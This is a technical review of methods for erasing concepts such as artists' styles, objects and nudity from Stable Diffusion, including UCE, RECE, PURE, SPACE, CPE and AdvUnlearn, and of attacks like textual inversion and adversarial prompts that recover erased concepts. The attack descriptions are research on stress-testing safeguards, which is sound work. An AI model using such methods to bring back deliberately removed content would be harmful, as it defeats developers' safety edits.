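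Erasing a whole superclass with UCE hardly worked. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 95.7 percent before the edit. Erasing furniture made no measurable difference. The edit worked best on indoor objects, where the rate fell from 86.0 to 61.6 percent.

The superclass result is less bad than it sounds, because UCE redirects the vectors on its list, and a developer who lists only "vehicle" has not listed "bicycle". Whether the edit should remove bicycles anyway depends on what the developer meant. A longer list is the obvious remedy, but it had mixed results in the benchmark. When the researchers erased all 63 attribute variants of "couch" or "teddy bear" at once, the edited models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the variants one after another worked much better. For UCE, a possible reason is that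 each edit starts from the matrix left by the previous one, so a series of edits can move the matrix further from the original than a single edit does. The larger change presumably also does more harm to other concepts.

Erasure can also cause attribute leakage in prompts that combine concepts. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model edited to erase "bench" may leave out the bench and draw a wooden bird. The unedited model put the attribute on the wrong object 35.0 percent of the time. After UCE, the rate was 52.1 percent, and it was higher still for the other five methods. The edit redirects the vector for "bench" but has little effect on the one for "wooden", and attention maps show the image regions linked to "wooden" moving from the bench to the bird.

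These results are consistent with the overlap calculation but don't prove it, because the benchmark measures how similar whole prompts are, or how many attributes separate them, not the overlap at each token and layer. ESD doesn't use the formula, yet it still drew the target in 32.8 percent of cases, about as often as UCE. Erasure that weakens with distance from the listed name is evidently a more general problem, and the formula specifies one way it can happen.

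### Searching for the vectors the list missed

A handwritten list of paraphrases will always miss some. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), or RECE, uses an algorithm to find them. After a UCE edit, it computes a vector that, when passed through the edited matrices, produces nearly the same output as the target concept did before the edit. It then redirects that vector to a harmless concept too, and repeats the process. Every step has a closed-form solution, so the procedure takes about three seconds.

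The one-target example shows why there is something to find. Let $a$ be the conditioning vector of the replacement, so that $v^*=Wa$. The edited matrix is then

$$W'=W\big(I+(a-c)c^T\big)$$

The determinant of the matrix in brackets is $a\cdot c$. If the target and its replacement are not orthogonal, this determinant is nonzero and the matrix has an inverse, so some input vector produces exactly the output that "Van Gogh" produced before the edit. The edit has changed which conditioning vector produces the concept, but the rest of the denoiser can still draw it. That vector may not correspond to any English prompt, but RECE can compute one close to it and block that one too.

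On the object benchmark, RECE draws the target in 23.1 percent of cases, compared with 30.0 percent for UCE. Accuracy on concepts it should have spared is 57.6 percent, compared with 66.9. It gives up about nine points of preservation for seven points of erasure, which is a poor exchange for a developer who mainly worries about ordinary paraphrases. (RECE does include a regularisation term to limit the damage.)

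RECE helps much more against adversarial prompts. *Empty SPACE* tests both methods on erased nudity, using prompts found by an automated search. The detector flagged 65.3 percent of the images from the UCE-edited model and 17.9 percent of those from the RECE-edited one. The two experiments differ in concept and model version, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that RECE would help more here. It searches for the vectors that best restore the old output, which is similar to searching for adversarial prompts, whereas a person who types "small red wooden car" does no such optimisation. RECE also searches only the inputs to cross-attention, while the suite of tests by Lu and colleagues includes other ways of probing an erased model.

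### Building the edit from what cross-attention produces

A different repair stops relying on the prompt's vectors to recognise the concept. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prompt's conditioning vectors describe its wording, while the activations from cross-attention describe what the model is about to draw. Two differently worded requests for a Picasso may have different conditioning vectors but still lead to similar activations.

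Their method, PURE (CASE in the paper's latest version), takes six short prompts that name the target, such as "painting by" followed by the artist. It runs the unedited model on each from ten random starting points for ten denoising steps, and averages the output of every cross-attention layer over the image. That gives 600 vectors per layer. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions that account for 95 percent of their variation. Let $P_F$ be the matrix that projects onto those directions, and $P_R$ the same for concepts to retain. The edit is

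$$W'=\big(I-P_F(I-P_R)\big)W$$

for both the key and value matrices. $I-P_R$ first sets aside whatever the output shares with the retained concepts, and the edit then removes the target's directions from what remains. UCE multiplies the old matrix on the right, where the conditioning vectors come in. PURE multiplies it on the left, where the keys and values come out, so it can act on any wording whose output points in the target's directions. This reasoning works better for the values than for the keys, because the recorded activations are weighted averages of values and the keys needn't use the same directions for the same things.

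To compare conditioning vectors with activations, Moon and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each, using the same six prompts. On longer and more varied descriptions of the target, the conditioning-vector classifier recognised 12 percent and the activation classifier about 65 percent. Restricting the activation classifier to six vectors per concept, the same number as the other, barely lowered its score, so its larger sample doesn't explain the gap. These scores measure recall, which doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that accepted every prompt would score 100 percent. The images provide stronger evidence. When the researchers rebuilt the edit from conditioning vectors and left the rest of the method unchanged, the share of images that showed the target rose from 13.9 to 39.2 percent, while other concepts survived almost equally well.

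The table averages results over three painters and three cartoon characters erased from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each target has 10,000 prompts that describe it in many ways. CURE is a closed-form method from 2025 that removes directions in the conditioning space, and PURE builds directly on it.

| Share of images in which a detector finds the concept | Erased painter | Other painters | Erased character | Other characters |
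|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 66.3% |
| UCE | 37.2% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 48.2% |
| CURE | 42.7% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 58.3% |
| PURE | 20.7% | 60.1% | 7.7% | 59.8% |

PURE beats CURE everywhere, but its advantage over UCE is less uniform. PURE erases painters better and does less damage to similar painters' styles. UCE erases characters more completely, even across thousands of phrasings, though PURE preserves other concepts better. Adversarial prompts recover painters in 17.4 percent of images under PURE and 32.7 percent under UCE, but they recover characters in 11.4 percent under PURE and only 1.1 percent under UCE. Varied wording alone therefore doesn't defeat UCE. A character like Pikachu may depend so heavily on its name that nearly every request for it overlaps heavily with the listed vector, whereas a style can come from many words at once.

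After UCE's edit for Picasso, the detector still found Picasso in 47.6 percent of images but found the other nine painters in only 4.9 percent. This is odd because an edit aimed at one name should affect that name most. The detector is a vision-language model that answers yes or no, and it may classify any vaguely modern painting as a Picasso, so the 37.2 percent in the table could overstate how much of the erased styles survived.

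PURE takes more computation to set up than UCE. With six prompts for the target and 54 for the concepts to retain, it needs 600 short runs of the image model. The averaging is necessary, because the edit erased almost nothing when it used activations from a single denoising step. The list of concepts to retain is just as important, because without it both kinds of edit removed Pikachu almost completely but badly damaged other characters. As the list grew longer, Pikachu soon came back under the edit built from conditioning vectors, much as the two-dimensional example suggests, and came back more slowly under PURE. The developer still has to choose which neighbouring concepts to retain, which Moon and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

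### Larger models and sparse projections

UCE is also less effective on larger models. Stable Diffusion XL, a successor to the 1.x models, has about 340 million parameters in its key and value matrices, compared with 19 million in version 1.5. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, but the CLIP Score for the style fell only from 33.81 to 33.56, and the pictures still looked like his. Raising the weight on the erasure term degraded the images before it removed the style. Moon and colleagues likewise found that edits built from conditioning vectors did little to suppress characters in this model.

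Novello and Tonello suspect that UCE spreads tiny changes over a huge number of weights. Their method, SPACE, keeps UCE's objective but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $W'$, which pushes small entries to exactly zero. With this penalty, the problem has no one-step solution, so SPACE repeats two operations up to 1,000 times. It takes a step that reduces UCE's objective, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any entry that would cross zero to zero. On the larger model, this takes under two minutes and leaves 80 to 90 percent of the entries at zero, which shrinks the stored projections from 630 to 188 megabytes.

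SPACE lowered the CLIP Score for Van Gogh to 30.00. Running all 1,000 steps without the sparsity penalty produced images much like UCE's, so the difference comes from the penalty rather than the repetition. On the adversarial nudity prompts with version 1.5, SPACE ranked between the other two methods, with 27.7 percent of images flagged at its medium setting.

SPACE noticeably damages neighbouring concepts. After it erased Van Gogh, CLIP accuracy was 72 percent for Van Gogh, but only 58 percent for Picasso and 74 percent for Warhol, compared with 98 and 96 percent under UCE, even though the edit was supposed to spare Picasso. *Empty SPACE* nevertheless calls this the best balance between erasure and preservation. Setting most of the projection weights to zero may instead make the model worse at telling artists apart, and Van Gogh may disappear partly for that reason. The results are also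 erratic, since Picasso's accuracy was 92 percent when SPACE erased Monet along with Van Gogh. They depend heavily on the strength of the penalty, which Novello and Tonello chose by trying a range of values for each kind of task.

### A gate instead of a linear change

UCE, RECE, PURE and SPACE all replace one matrix with another, so the correction is proportional to the input. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such edit can reliably erase one concept while sparing a wide range of others.

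They first prove that the change in a cross-attention layer's output is at most a constant times the size of $\Delta W_K e$ plus another constant times the size of $\Delta W_V e$, where $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the changes to the two matrices. They then ask how large $\Delta W e$ is for a typical concept that should survive. Suppose the vectors of such concepts form clusters. Cluster $r$ has centre $\mu_r$, a share $\pi_r$ of the vectors, and the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. For a single vector, the average is

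$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta W e\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_r\pi_r\sigma_r^2\Big)\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2+\sum_r\pi_r\lVert\Delta W\mu_r\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. A careful edit can make the second term vanish by leaving the cluster centres alone. The first term depends only on how big the edit is. In the overlap example, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F$ equals the length of the correction $v^*-Wc$, so shrinking it means erasing less.

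The argument is weak because it only gives an upper bound, which an output can stay well within, and because it assumes that each cluster spreads equally in all directions. If surviving concepts hardly vary along the direction that the edit responds to, a linear edit can be strong and do little harm. Still, the heavy losses among neighbouring concepts in the benchmarks suggest that the problem occurs in practice.

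The proposed remedy, called CPE, leaves the projection matrices as they are and adds a correction with a gate on it:

$$We\ \text{ becomes }\ We+(\text{gate})\times\Delta We$$

In simplified form, the gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole prompt, ideally 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. (The actual module also mixes information between token positions.) Lee and colleagues give the example of erasing Bill Clinton while keeping Bill Murray. Because the two names share the token "Bill", a correction that responds to each token separately will tend to affect images of both men. A gate that takes the neighbouring tokens into account can distinguish them.

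A gate that opens only for the target may also stay shut for a paraphrase, which then gets no correction, whereas a linear edit would have applied a tenth of it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinearity can hinder erasure over a broad area when training has only a few examples of the target. They therefore alternate between searching for additions to the target's vectors that restore the old output and retraining the gate to open for them. This resembles RECE's cycle, but uses gradient descent instead of closed-form steps. A further loss keeps the correction small for a sample of similar concepts, which a language model helps to collect.

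Lee and colleagues report that CPE erases celebrities and art styles with less damage to other concepts than earlier methods, including UCE, and that it withstands adversarial prompts better. However, the developer has to train a separate module for every concept and run it with every image. The nonlinear gate cannot be merged into the projection matrix, so anyone who has the weights can delete it and recover the original projections.

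## Learned embeddings tested against seven erasure methods

RECE searches for the conditioning vectors that an edit missed, so the developer can block them. Anyone with the edited model can run a similar search to bring the concept back. Pham and colleagues did this in 2023 with textual inversion, searching over word embeddings instead of conditioning vectors. Without changing any weights, they recovered erased objects, styles and faces from models edited with all seven methods they tested.

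### How textual inversion finds a word

Textual inversion adds a placeholder to the model's vocabulary, a made-up word with its own word embedding $v$. The user pairs a few pictures of one thing with neutral captions such as "a photo of" followed by the placeholder. An optimiser then adjusts $v$ until the denoiser predicts the noise in those pictures as well as it can. Gal and colleagues define the result as

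$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{z,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y,v))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z$ is the latent of one of the pictures, $y$ is a caption, and $c(y,v)$ holds the caption's conditioning vectors when the placeholder has the embedding $v$. This is the loss that trained the denoiser in the first place, but here the weights $\theta$ and the text encoder stay fixed. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, only the 768 numbers in $v$ change.

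To improve $v$, the optimiser computes how a small change in each number would affect the error. It does this by tracing the error backwards through the denoiser, the cross-attention projections and the encoder layers. The calculation passes through whatever weights the developer edited, so the optimiser can adapt to the edit even if its location isn't specified, whereas a person trying paraphrases has only the finished pictures to go by.

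Because $v$ is trained to reproduce pictures, it can capture details that a description leaves out. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe objects in up to 30 words, well enough for an artist to recreate them. The learned embeddings reproduced details such as the colour pattern on a teapot more faithfully than these descriptions did.

### Points that no prompt can reach

Each position in an ordinary prompt holds one of the 49,408 vectors in the embedding table, so prompts of $n$ tokens correspond to at most $49{,}408^n$ separate points. A learned embedding can lie anywhere in the 768-dimensional space, including between the table's vectors and far outside them. A small change to the embedding makes a small change to the conditioning vectors, so the optimiser can reach conditioning vectors that no sequence of real tokens produces exactly.

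This matters because learned embeddings tend to end up far from the vocabulary, so there may be no real prompt that comes close enough. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that learned embeddings often have lengths above 20, while vectors for real tokens have a length of about 0.4. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap in Stable Diffusion, where a learned embedding was more than 50 times as long as the average vector for words such as "black" and "ceramic".

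The encoder also turns a very long vector less than a short one. Each encoder layer adds an update to the vector it receives, and it computes that update from a rescaled copy, so the update doesn't grow with the vector. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21 degrees per layer for ordinary learned embeddings, compared with 34 degrees for a variant of their own that keeps the length normal. The smaller turn presumably gives the optimiser more direct control over what reaches the denoiser. The drawback is that a very long embedding can keep the rest of the prompt from appearing in the image. For example, a prompt for a painting of a learned dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

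Research on both language models and image models supports the same ordering. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which studied language models, treats the performance of freely chosen input vectors as an upper bound on what a search over real tokens can achieve, because real tokens supply only some of the possible vectors. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced an encoder edit called AdvUnlearn and found that learned embeddings bypassed it more often than three kinds of search over real tokens did.

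A concept can also have many working embeddings. *SuMa* (2025) ran textual inversion in successive rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the tokens from the first four rounds all carried significant information about the target concept. Blocking one learned embedding is therefore unlikely to erase the concept.

### Seven methods before and after inversion

Pham and colleagues tested every erasure method for Stable Diffusion they knew of by 19 September 2023. ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia change the model's weights. Selective Amnesia fine-tunes the model to draw something unrelated when prompted with the target's name, while a penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for other images. For the objects in this test, the unrelated images were of kangaroos. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights unchanged and alter the guidance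 rule during sampling.

The researchers called their attack Concept Inversion, but later papers often call it CCE, after the title of the 2023 paper. It remains a standard test. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses it as one of three attacks.

For each erased model, Pham and colleagues learned a new embedding from pictures of the erased object and used it in place of the object's name. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier recognised the target, averaged over ten kinds of object. The unedited model scores 77.9 percent when prompted with the object's name.

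| Where the method acts | Method | Prompted by name | Prompted with a learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention projections | UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Denoiser outside cross-attention | ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Denoiser outside cross-attention | Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Denoiser outside cross-attention | Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Location not stated for objects | Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% |
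| Guidance rule | Negative Prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Guidance rule | Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% |

When prompted by name, four of the five weight-edited models appear to have erased the target almost perfectly, with Selective Amnesia the exception. With learned embeddings, the five models drew the target in about half of the images on average. Ablating Concepts had the lowest rate when prompted by name, with one recognisable target in 2,500 images, but nearly half of its images showed the target when learned embeddings were used.

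Editing outside cross-attention gave no clear protection. ESD and UCE change different parts of the denoiser, yet their recovery rates differ by less than one percentage point. Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia have lower recovery rates, but the location of their edits may not be the reason. Forget-Me-Not's average includes three objects (chain saws, churches and English springers, a breed of spaniel) that inversion almost never recovered. Pham and colleagues found that the models edited to erase these three were also bad at drawing unrelated things. Over the other seven objects, the recovery rate is 64 percent, slightly higher than for ESD or UCE over all ten. Selective Amnesia did resist inversion for several objects, but it had barely erased churches to begin with, since the classifier still found a church in 56.2 percent of images when the prompt named one.

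The results vary more between objects than between methods. Parachutes came back in 92 to 94 percent of images for four of the five weight edits, close to the unedited model's 96.2 percent. Golf balls came back in 18.6 percent of images under UCE and 74.4 percent under Forget-Me-Not. Under UCE, French horns rose from 0.4 to 99.4 percent, while tench reached only 20.6 percent. A method's average over ten objects is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will keep another object from coming back.

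Inversion also recovered people and styles. In Pham and colleagues' full results, the average detection rate for two film actors across all seven methods rose from 8.15 percent before inversion to 65.6 percent after it. The paper also gives an average of 67.13 percent after inversion, but that covers only the four methods in its main text. To test styles, 50 people rated on a five-point scale how closely images matched an artist's real work. The average rose from 1.31 for the erased models to 3.7 with learned embeddings, which was higher than the rating for the unedited model prompted with the artist's name.

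### Why guidance rules were hard to attack but gave little protection

The table shows the fullest recovery of erased concepts for Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, but Pham and colleagues had to adapt the textual inversion objective for each because the ordinary version failed. They call Safe Latent Diffusion the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent.

The guidance formula explains why ordinary inversion fails against Negative Prompt. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the denoiser's prediction for the unwanted concept's name, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ its prediction for the null text, and $\epsilon_*$ its prediction for the learned embedding. With Negative Prompt, the sampler uses

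$$\epsilon_n+\alpha(\epsilon_*-\epsilon_n)$$

The weights are those of the unedited model, so ordinary inversion tends to find an embedding that acts much like the name. Then $\epsilon_*$ is close to $\epsilon_n$, and the guidance nearly vanishes. To restore the usual picture, the expression has to equal $\epsilon_\varnothing+\alpha(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$, the ordinary guided prediction for the name. Solving for $\epsilon_*$ gives

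$$\epsilon_*=\epsilon_n+\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}(\epsilon_n-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With $\alpha=7.5$, the fraction is 0.87, so the learned embedding's prediction has to overshoot the name's prediction by almost the whole difference between the predictions for the name and the null text. Ordinary inversion doesn't train the embedding to overshoot, because its loss leaves out the guidance rule. The adapted objective includes the rule, so it trains the embedding to cancel the rule's effect.

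Safe Latent Diffusion is harder because its safety term at each step depends on the terms from earlier steps. An exact calculation would have to store them all, which takes a great deal of memory, so Pham and colleagues approximated it from a subset of the steps. The table reports results for the medium strength. The maximum strength was the hardest to bypass, but it can change a picture's content entirely.

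The difficulty of the search therefore doesn't show how completely the concept can be recovered. A guidance rule makes the search harder, but the denoiser keeps everything it originally learned, so a successful search recovers nearly all of the concept. A weight edit leaves the ordinary search working but may damage some of what the denoiser learned about the concept. The protection from a guidance rule matters mainly for a hosted service that controls its own sampler and lets users upload embeddings, since anyone who runs the sampler can switch the rule off.

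### Do the methods only filter inputs?

Pham and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that the seven methods act as input filters. On this view, a method lowers $P(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image $x$ of the concept given an input $y$, but only for certain inputs. Removing the concept altogether would require lowering the marginal probability $P(x)$, which accounts for every possible input and which nobody can calculate for a model of this size. In the first version of the paper, they described the methods as "merely remapping the concept in token space". In the conference version, they conclude more cautiously that there is "some degree of input filtering".

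Their most direct evidence is that embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced his style in the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. This fits the later wording better than the earlier one. If an edit had moved his style to a new location in the embedding space, an embedding for that location should not produce the style in the original model. An embedding that works in both models suggests that the original model could already produce the style from it, and that the edit didn't change this. The published examples cover ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia and Safe Latent Diffusion, but not UCE. UCE's formula can make a different conditioning vector produce the old output, so remapping remains possible there.

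The learned embeddings also worked in prompts that placed the concept in new scenes. On CLIP-based measures, the erased models produced these scenes about as well as the original model, which suggests that inversion had recovered more than a few fixed pictures.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, then looked at how much of the input space such a filter covers. They learned embeddings for Van Gogh's style at different cosine similarities to the embedding of his name (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles). A model edited with ESD suppressed the style for embeddings near the name but still produced it for many that were further away.

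Without a constraint on the angle, most searches end far from the name. Ordinary textual inversion learned 50 embeddings for Van Gogh's style, and their cosine similarities to his name centred around 0.0. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so by this measure the learned embeddings are no closer to "Van Gogh" than random vectors are. Angle is a sensible measure here because Kim and colleagues found that the vectors closest in direction to "apple" belong to words such as "apples", "fruit" and "peach", while the closest by plain distance belong to unrelated strings.

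However, the encoder may turn two word embeddings with zero similarity into similar conditioning vectors, and UCE's correction depends on the overlap between those vectors. The finding does rule out the simple defence of rejecting any uploaded embedding close to the name of an erased concept.

A toy experiment in the same paper tests the filtering claim more thoroughly. The researchers trained a small diffusion model on handwritten digits, using eight numbers as input instead of a prompt, and fine-tuned it to draw other digits when asked for a zero. A classifier then recognised a zero in 1.4 percent of the images generated from the usual input for zero. The researchers also searched a grid of 390,625 possible inputs, with five values for each of the eight numbers, and found some that still produced a zero with very high probability.

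They compared this with a task vector edit, which doesn't depend on the concept's name. This method fine-tunes the U-Net to draw the target under an empty caption, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. In the toy model, this lowered the probability of a zero across the whole grid. In Stable Diffusion, the classifier recognised the ten objects in 10.8 percent of images when the prompt named them, and in 0.2 percent with learned embeddings. ESD also edits the U-Net but has the opposite pattern, with 0.2 percent by name and 60.1 percent with learned embeddings. One likely reason is that ESD's training depends on the concept's name. An edit to the right part of the model can therefore still behave like a filter if its training covers only a few inputs.

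Making the task vector edit strong enough to resist inversion can damage unrelated images. Resistance to inversion also doesn't prove that the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues found that a task vector model resisted textual inversion but still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when they gave it part of the painting.

### Whether inversion reveals knowledge or adds it

All of this assumes that the erased model supplies the concept. But the search uses real pictures of the target, so the embedding could carry information from those pictures into a model that has none. The embedding's 768 numbers take up about three kilobytes at standard 32-bit precision, enough for a fairly detailed description.

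This objection is serious because Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion for things a model had never seen, such as a user's own toy or mug. The AdvUnlearn paper attributes the strength of the attack partly to "the representation of objects not encountered during training". A successful inversion may therefore show only that the model can still draw shapes, colours and textures, and that the embedding combines them in the right way. The human ratings of art styles are compatible with this, since the learned embeddings matched the artists better than their names did in the unedited model. The embeddings may have captured information from the example pictures, or drawn out knowledge that the names only partly retrieve.

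In the first of two controls, Pham and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions, for four characters from animated films. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy a few times, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all, because his film came out after the dataset. Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked much better for the two common characters. But four characters is a small sample, and the two rare ones may also have been harder to draw.

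The second control removes that problem by using the same target in both conditions. The researchers trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros, and tried to recover a zero from each. Inversion worked significantly worse on the model trained without zeros.

Both controls suggest that recovery depends heavily on what the model learned in training. Inversion may still add something, because "worse" could mean partial success, and the paper shows only sample images for both controls, without recovery rates. A model of handwritten digits also has far fewer parts to combine than Stable Diffusion. A model trained without English springers may still have learned many other spaniels, so an embedding might need to supply only the differences.

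The task vector results indirectly support the controls. Inversion failed almost completely on those models, with no object above 0.5 percent, so an embedding learned from pictures of a French horn isn't enough to make every model draw one. This is weaker evidence than a test on a model never trained on French horns, because subtracting the task vector may push the model away from the object's features and make the object harder to draw than if the model had never been trained on it.

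Language models show a similar limit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained networks to predict the tosses of coins with random biases, then tried to adapt the networks with learned input vectors. The vectors consistently improved predictions on new tasks, but they couldn't make the networks predict optimally for a mixture of two particular coins. Changing the weights allowed more flexibility. Learned inputs can evidently do more than real tokens, but the fixed weights still limit them.

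*TINA+* (2026), which tests erased models without text, likewise warns that regenerating a concept is not enough evidence that the model still contains it, because the image may come from a path inconsistent with the normal diffusion process. To measure how much of the recovery comes from the model, researchers would have to run the same inversion on an erased model and on one trained without the concept, then compare the rates. Pham and colleagues ran the inversion on a model trained without the concept only for handwritten zeros. The recovery rates for the ten objects in their main test are therefore best read as upper limits on how much the erased models retained in a form that a word embedding can reach.

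## AdvUnlearn and HiRM: erasing a concept in the text encoder

A learned embedding has to pass through every layer of the text encoder before it reaches the denoiser, so editing those layers could in principle stop it. Pham and colleagues' attacks don't show whether this works, because none of the seven methods they attacked changes the encoder layers. AdvUnlearn (2024) and HiRM (2026) both do, and both build on an experiment that traced where in the encoder a prompt's visual content forms.

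### How causal tracing works

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares three runs of Stable Diffusion on the same caption, for example one that asks for an aeroplane in the style of Van Gogh. The first run is unmodified. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears from the picture. In the third, they keep the noise but copy in one layer's output from the first run. If copying that output restores the style, they call that output a causal state.

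They repeated this layer by layer on about 1,300 captions covering objects, styles, colours and actions. CLIP Score measured how well each picture matched its caption, and people's ratings of a small sample set the threshold for a successful restoration. In the encoder, a single state met this threshold for all four kinds of attribute, namely the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the phrase. The larger encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the same result.

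In the denoiser, by contrast, causal states were scattered throughout. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, while restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle brought back only actions. The researchers also replaced the whole caption with noise at every later cross-attention layer and restored a single convolutional block. The right object still appeared in their sample pictures, which supports Gandikota and colleagues' view that the denoiser can form a concept without information from the prompt.

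Tracing shows which single repair is enough to bring an attribute back, which is weaker than showing where the model stores it. The first layer may stand out only because it comes first. Noise in a name spreads, block by block, to the words and filler that follow. After a repair in the first layer, the remaining blocks can still pass the right content to those later positions. A repair in the eighth block fixes one position after the noise has already spread to its neighbours.

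### Diff-QuickFix

Basu and colleagues used the finding to design an edit, Diff-QuickFix, which changes one matrix in the encoder. This is the output matrix $W$ of the first self-attention layer, which the layer applies after its attention step. For each concept, let $k_i$ be the input that the name's last token brings to this matrix, and $v_i$ the output that the old matrix gives for a substitute such as "painting". The new matrix $W'$ minimises

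$$\sum_i\lVert W'k_i-v_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2$$

and the solution is

$$W'=\Big(\lambda W+\sum_i v_ik_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

This is UCE's least-squares problem without any named concepts to preserve, and $\lambda$ serves the same purpose as UCE's artificial axes. But UCE's matrices feed directly into the denoiser's attention, while Diff-QuickFix's matrix is followed by almost the whole encoder. The formula therefore gives the change at the first layer, but not how far the conditioning vectors move.

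The edit takes less than a second. On the styles and objects from Ablating Concepts, its CLIP Scores were comparable to those of slower fine-tuning methods. One edit covering 50 artists lowered the average match between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. When the researchers applied the same formula to any of the other eleven self-attention layers, the pictures hardly changed. This doesn't settle what the first layer stores, because an edit to a later layer that responds to the name's last token would also miss any information that had already spread to other token positions.

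In sample images, the edit for Van Gogh still worked when the prompt misspelled his name or used a description that avoided it, but failed when the prompt asked for the *Starry Night* painting. Another edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris scenery. Basu and colleagues point out that the concept remains in the U-Net, so an optimised prompt could still retrieve it.

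### AdvUnlearn as a two-level optimisation

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* searches for such prompts while the edit is still in progress. Its method, AdvUnlearn, borrows from adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers that trains them on inputs designed to fool them. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta$ the weights under edit, and $c$ the prompt for the target. The problem has two levels:

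$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{with}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

The lower level, on the right, is the attack, which searches for an altered prompt $c'$ that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model did for the concept. The upper level then changes the weights to erase the concept under that prompt, using the loss from ESD, which trains a model to steer away from a concept when a prompt asks for it. Each round begins with a new attack on the latest weights, so the edit targets a weakness that remained after the previous round.

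The attack places an optimised vector, which needn't match any real token, before the concept's name. Replacing the name or adding a vector to it produced weaker edits, with final attack success rates of 37 and 45 percent respectively, compared with 21 percent when the vector was placed before the name.

Adversarial training alone damaged ordinary images, so the upper level has a second term:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\tilde c)\rVert_2^2$$

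Here $\tilde c$ is one of 243 simple prompts for everyday things, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training preserves the model's old predictions for them. A language model removed any prompts that might evoke the target, and without this filter the attack success rate rose from 21 to 38 percent. A prompt that overlaps with the target presumably trains the model to keep part of what the edit should remove.

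### The same objective on the U-Net and the encoder

The AdvUnlearn paper applied its own objective and ESD's to both the U-Net and the text encoder. The concept to erase was nudity, the standard test case in this literature. The attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for a few real tokens to put in front of a prompt.

| Method | Part edited | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
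| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| ESD with adversarial training only | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

ESD on the text encoder has by far the lowest attack success rate, at 3.52 percent, but its FID of 59.10 means that the quality of ordinary images fell badly. Every prompt passes through the encoder, so an unconstrained change there affects every image. Given this damage, the low attack success rate is poor evidence that ESD removed only the target concept.

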